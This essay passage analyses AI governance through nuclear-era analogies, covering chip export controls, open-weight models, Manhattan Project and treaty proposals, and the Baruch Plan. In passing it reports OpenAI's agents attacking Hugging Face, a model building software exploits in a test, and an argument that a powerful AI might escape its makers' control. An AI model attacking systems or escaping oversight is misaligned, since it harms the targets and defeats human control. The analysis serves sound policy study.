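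Companies that follow the leading AI developers can reach similar performance with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 easily outscored GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 but may have taken 11 times as many calculations, though Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. These estimates leave out failed experiments, which probably cost the leader more because a follower already knows that the goal is reachable.

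### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them.

These export controls have kept China short of computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply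 of this memory in 2028, the company's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its chips around the world because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Large data centers are almost as hard to hide as the wartime plants in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. Buildings with little cooling were unlikely to hold AI chips. In some images, blurred fan blades showed that the equipment was running.

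Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Later in November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowered that figure to between 5 and 6 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

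Chips are also harder to control than uranium because they are small and companies buy millions of them for ordinary business. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, nearly as many as Huawei has running at Horinger. A satellite can show that a data center is operating, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

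The controls have also reduced China's chip supply more than the quality of its models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the leading models, partly because following other developers takes fewer resources than leading. A chip shortage does more to limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Those limits will matter more as AI does more of the research.

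The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping export controls on chips. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is a good reason to think the controls still work, at least in limiting how much computing power China has. Chip controls can slow the training of new models for years, but they cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded.

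### RAND's comparison with nuclear technology and encryption

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four earlier technologies. The nuclear case is encouraging for anyone who wants to control chips. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired them, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Governments could not keep the science secret, but they did better at controlling fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which they could monitor.

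Encryption is a discouraging precedent for controlling the spread of model weights. In the 1970s, academics invented a way for strangers to exchange coded messages securely, and the National Security Agency feared losing its ability to read foreign communications. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades, but determined users abroad got it anyway. American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that still caused trouble in 2023. Vermeer therefore tells policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

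AI resembles nuclear technology while a company is training a frontier model, because training requires a vast, visible facility. Once the company publishes the model's weights, AI is much more like encryption. But AI is easier to control than encryption because perhaps a dozen companies can train an advanced model, whereas a few mathematicians could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer. Each company decides whether to publish its model, so a law can regulate the companies before publication.

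Vermeer suggests genetic engineering, where scientists developed shared rules, as a model if dangerous AI becomes cheap to build. He adds that the biologists broadly agreed on the risks, while AI researchers do not.

### The arguments for and against openness

Open weights let hospitals and companies run a model without sending private data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can examine how the model works, which some of AISI's safety research requires. Openness also keeps a few American companies from deciding who may use AI and for what, a power that worries many people who accept the case for safety rules.

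Open-weight models can also help with defense. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. A company in that position has an obvious reason not to depend on OpenAI. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers move faster, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a gang can.

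Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives evidence for Papadatos's view. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. If that cost falls as fast as the cost of Roodman's tests, it will be about $77 after one year.

Criminals already use these models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all those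 it had seen.

The British evidence shows that open models cause real harm, but it does not yet show that the harm is catastrophic. It also shows that keeping weights private does not stop all misuse, because people resell access. For hacking, waiting to publish open models until defenders have used the best closed models to fix their software might keep most of the benefits of openness.

Delay would help much less if a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, because a software update can't protect people from a new disease. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models it tested, although it did not check whether the answers were correct. Removing dangerous material from the training data may not be enough either, because users can add it back, as one did with the virus genomes left out of Evo 2's training data. The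 case for testing a model before publication, and keeping the weights private if it fails, is strongest for biological weapons.

No such test is compulsory for all open-weight makers. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk had so far covered some closed models but no open ones. Congress could make tests compulsory for Amazon and Thinking Machines, but only the Chinese government could do so for Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

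## Proposals to put advanced AI under a single project

No group of companies or governments can now stop everyone else from building advanced AI. Several proposals would create such a group, and people with different goals cite the Manhattan Project to argue for one. Some want the United States to build a very powerful AI before China does, while others want nobody to build one until it is safe. The first goal requires a project to speed up whenever a rival gets close. The second requires it to get rivals to stop too.

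### Programs to beat China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its first recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The essay *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* quotes the few-line proposal in full. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX rating," which puts government orders ahead of everyone else's.

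The companies would keep their computers and their models. A DX rating would give the government priority on every chip Nvidia sells, but would not let it seize property. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch, and that the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and everything it made. If the government only bought from AI companies, it could cancel its contracts, but the companies would carry on with their other customers.

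According to the essay, the commission left open who would lead the program, whether the companies would merge and who would then choose between their technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would release the result to the public. The essay also expresses doubt that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China could gather its chips in one place and supply them with power very quickly. That worry looks weaker now that the United States has about seven times more AI computing power than China. The question about leadership matters more here, because nobody can call off a program that has no leader.

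WPLN, a Tennessee radio station, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge on February 28, 2025, and said it was critical that the United States "wins this race." According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out AI models on research problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic took part. That December, Wright and other officials met 24 technology companies to discuss the Genesis Mission, a program to bring AI into government science, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. The companies participated as partners, and neither event gave the government a way to halt their work.

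The administration has also rejected the idea behind a single project. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) says that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers," and putting all frontier work into a single project would require doing so.

It may also be too late for a wartime-style program to add much. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that private companies already have most of the investment and know-how, so governments have lost the chance to monopolize AI. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that more money would speed up a state's push toward AGI only after researchers had broken the problem into parts that many teams could work on at once. In 1932 no budget would have produced a bomb within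 three years, but by 1942 physicists knew which problems they had to solve.

Levin and Maas put the Manhattan Project's peak cost at about 0.4 percent of the American economy, equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They imagined an AI program 10 to 100 times larger than any existing project, which would be beyond the means of private companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone now spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. A program 10 to 100 times larger would cost $400 billion to $4 trillion a year, and the higher figure is more than a tenth of the American economy. Because AI companies already spend so heavily, a government could merge them, guard them or slow them down, but it would struggle to outspend them by much.

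### What the Super Intelligence Force controls

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force of officials meant to coordinate federal action on AI, not a single project as its name might suggest. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that one of its aims is to keep regulation light.

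*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the government task force's first official meeting, on October 15. The task force adopted a charter that gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on the risks from the president's science advisers. One of its leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated." The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

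The Force therefore owns no computers and has not announced any power to stop a training run or a release. If the reporting system works, officials would hear sooner about attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, had already seen a more "custodial" attitude in two presidential directives that June. But nobody on the Force has authority over AI comparable to that of Groves, who could have canceled the Trinity test.

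### Nationalization

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because the "tech oligarchs" who control AI are too untrustworthy to keep that control. He points to researchers who think their work could kill everyone and continue anyway. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would have federal regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model would not make smaller harms legal. His stronger point is that people outside the companies cannot see what happens inside and have to guess.

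If the government nationalized the companies, it would own their computers and model weights, and officials could halt a training run. A president probably could not nationalize them alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize steel mills without Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whoever took over Anthropic as a going concern would presumably also take on its $895 billion in spending commitments and the pressure they create to continue development.

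Nationalization would also leave the decision with very few people. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority, and some members of Congress want more than one person to decide whether to use the weapons first. Gibbons makes the comparison to warn about company heads, but it is an equally strong argument against nationalization, which could put AI under the same president unless the law creating the project also gave other people the power to refuse.

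### A joint laboratory

Several governments could own the project together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and notes that policy proposals often borrow from nuclear institutions. One model for a shared project is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up in 1954. In an AI version, the member governments would pay for the computers and a council of their representatives would decide what to train.

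CERN has no power to stop others from doing physics, and a joint AI laboratory without such power would only add another competitor. It would also need far more money than CERN has. Levin and Maas put the full cost of running CERN's large collider at over $1 billion a year, and Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than two weeks. A joint laboratory could control frontier AI only if its members banned the same work everywhere else. Private companies would then have to stop that work or do it for the laboratory.

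### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban of this kind, without a laboratory at first. They work at MIRI and want governments to stop progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement, and they would press other countries to join. The main rules are:

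- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI more capable. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

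Companies would keep their computers and could keep selling their existing models. Countries would enforce the rules with inspections, intelligence and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project that broke them. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Before it is lifted, they would want to see years of success in alignment research, and perhaps a single, globally monitored project to build advanced AI.

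The limit on training would not last without the ban on research, though most people will object to the ban. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a company could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the limit after about 1.6 years, since 3^1.6 is about 5.8. They think governments could enforce the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

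That count does not include AI. Scher and colleagues concede that once models can do much of the research themselves, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that this would be far more intrusive than controlling training alone. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. The simpler version of the treaty, without controls on running models, may therefore have come too late.

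A treaty could also collapse quickly. Levin and Maas warn that states will cooperate easily while AGI looks distant, but that their incentives could reverse once a short, intense effort seems enough to build it. Under the MIRI plan, the chips would still exist, so a country that withdrew could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would also end the safe uses of AI. They admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

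| Proposal | Who would own the computers | Who could halt work | What would happen to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's program, 2024 | The companies | Nobody specified | They get contracts and fill government orders first |
| "Manhattan Project 2," 2025 | Companies and national laboratories, as now | Nobody new | They become partners |
| Nationalization | The government | Government officials | The government takes them over and pays the owners |
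| Joint laboratory with a ban on rivals | Member governments | The members' council | They stop frontier work or do it for the laboratory |
| MIRI's treaty | The present owners, under monitoring | The United States and China, at first | They can sell existing models but not build better ones |

The commission and Wright wanted to win the race to build advanced AI, while MIRI wants to stop it. Nationalization or a joint laboratory could serve either purpose. Only the treaty, or a joint laboratory that included China and was backed by a ban on competing projects, would create a community that controlled the technology as a whole.

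### Would one American project be safer?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought say it is unclear whether merging the American companies would reduce racing. A merger would leave fewer competitors, but they think it might intensify the race with China.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of a merger on safety depends partly on whether it changes the enmity between teams. When no team knows anyone's skill, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Suppose that three American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the three American companies merge and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to zero. If the merger turns a mostly commercial rivalry into a contest between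 two governments and enmity doubles, the chance returns to 50 percent.

Another argument for a merger is better security. A state can vet staff and use its own intelligence services, and one site is easier to guard than three. But a single site is also a more obvious target, and Hadshar and Davidson are unsure which effect is larger. Soldiers guarded Los Alamos, yet Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Hatz reports that Ord concluded from this that even an AI project with that level of security would have rivals close behind, so it could not leave its safety research until the end and expect to have time for it.

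A single project would help with the unilateralist's curse, because one overoptimistic company could no longer go ahead with a dangerous model on its own. But this assumes that the project's leaders would judge as well as the companies' leaders do. They might judge worse, because fewer people could correct them. The public learned about the ignored warnings at OpenAI from a newspaper. In a classified project, an employee who talked to a reporter might go to prison, and a written objection could end up in a secret file, as Szilard's petition did.

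Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power and conclude that several projects would probably be better than one. If a government had the only frontier AI in its country, neither it nor the few people running the project would have a domestic rival with comparable technology. Scher and colleagues think the present course is leading to a similar concentration of power, with perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. Both views could be right, but a merger would still put a few people in control sooner, because competing companies at least limit one another for now.

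A single project might also provoke the rival it was meant to beat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would resist another state's attempt to dominate them with AI. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could sabotage its data centers. One enormous government site would be easy for a saboteur to find, as the satellite images of Horinger suggest.

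*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. A state would race only if it believed that the winner would gain overwhelming power. But a rival that believed this too would have good reason to attack before it lost the race. An AI powerful enough to overwhelm another state might also escape its makers' control, or let a few officials overwhelm their own democracy.

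This argument is strong against an openly declared sprint and weaker against a merger meant to slow development, but a foreign government might not be able to tell the two apart. Both would be large, heavily guarded American projects with the best engineers and most of the chips. To convince China that the purpose was caution, the United States would probably have to let Chinese inspectors in, which would undo some of the security that made the merger attractive.

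### Was the wartime race a mistake?

Programs to win a race are based on the assumption that there is one. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for such programs because Germany was hardly racing to build a bomb. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb program. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Manhattan Project formally began two months later. An opinion piece on Common Dreams uses this history to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI.

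The Americans had good reasons for their fear, however. Germans had discovered fission, and by April 1939 officials in Berlin were discussing how to secure the country's uranium. If losing a real race would be four times as bad as starting a needless one, a sprint makes sense when the chance that the rival is racing is above 20 percent, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A well-informed physicist could easily have put the chance that high in 1939, or even in 1942.

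Continuing the project is much harder to defend once the evidence changed. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, left that winter after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else did. By then the project had its own momentum and a new target in Japan. A government that starts an AI sprint out of fear of China should expect the same difficulty stopping if the fear proves wrong.

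The United States made a similar mistake in the 1950s. In November 1957 a government panel warned of a "missile gap," and intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans in those years, later wrote that the fear "was based on illusion."

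Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. A month before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was four years away. Kuiken expressed a similar worry when he told Axios that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. But an American sprint could cause the Chinese sprint it was meant to beat, so good information about China is very valuable. Kuiken's approach would be reasonable if an American sprint had no effect on China.

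Information about Chinese AI is much better than what the physicists had about the German bomb program in 1942. Chinese companies publish their best models, and anyone can test them. These companies are certainly competing, and they are only about three months behind American ones. China's largest known AI data centers are far smaller than the American ones, which is some evidence that its government is not making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that any country has a large secret AI facility today, though they expect this could change.

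### The Baruch Plan

Some people who accept a race to build advanced AI hope that the winner will share control afterward. The United States was in roughly the winner's position in 1946, when it had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up.

In March 1946, a State Department committee report that Oppenheimer helped write proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Nations would not have to trust one another's promises, because any country caught mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding penalties that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

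The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded another bomb at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin might have refused any plan, since Soviet scientists were already building a bomb with help from Fuchs's information. The Franck Report had warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement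 harder to reach.

Whatever the reason, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not lead to international control. Within four years a second country had them, and nine do now. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's approach partly shares this weakness, because he wants to protect the American lead with export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. MIRI's treaty avoids the problem between the United States and China, because the United States would give up its lead at the start. Other countries would still be accepting rules written by those two governments.

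The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only after the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. By that standard, a treaty on AI is more likely while China is a few months behind than after a successful American sprint. But unlike the superpowers of 1968, which agreed about what a nuclear weapon could do, American and Chinese leaders do not agree about what superintelligence could do. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar bargain is unlikely until they do.

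Hatz argues that failed precedents like the Baruch Plan are still useful because they show what not to copy and make radical proposals easier to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe call the years just after the war a rare period when powerful people seriously considered giving up a monopoly. In 1946, American officials were offering to give up control of something their government already owned, whereas an American president who wanted to make a similar offer about AI today would first have to get control of it from the companies.
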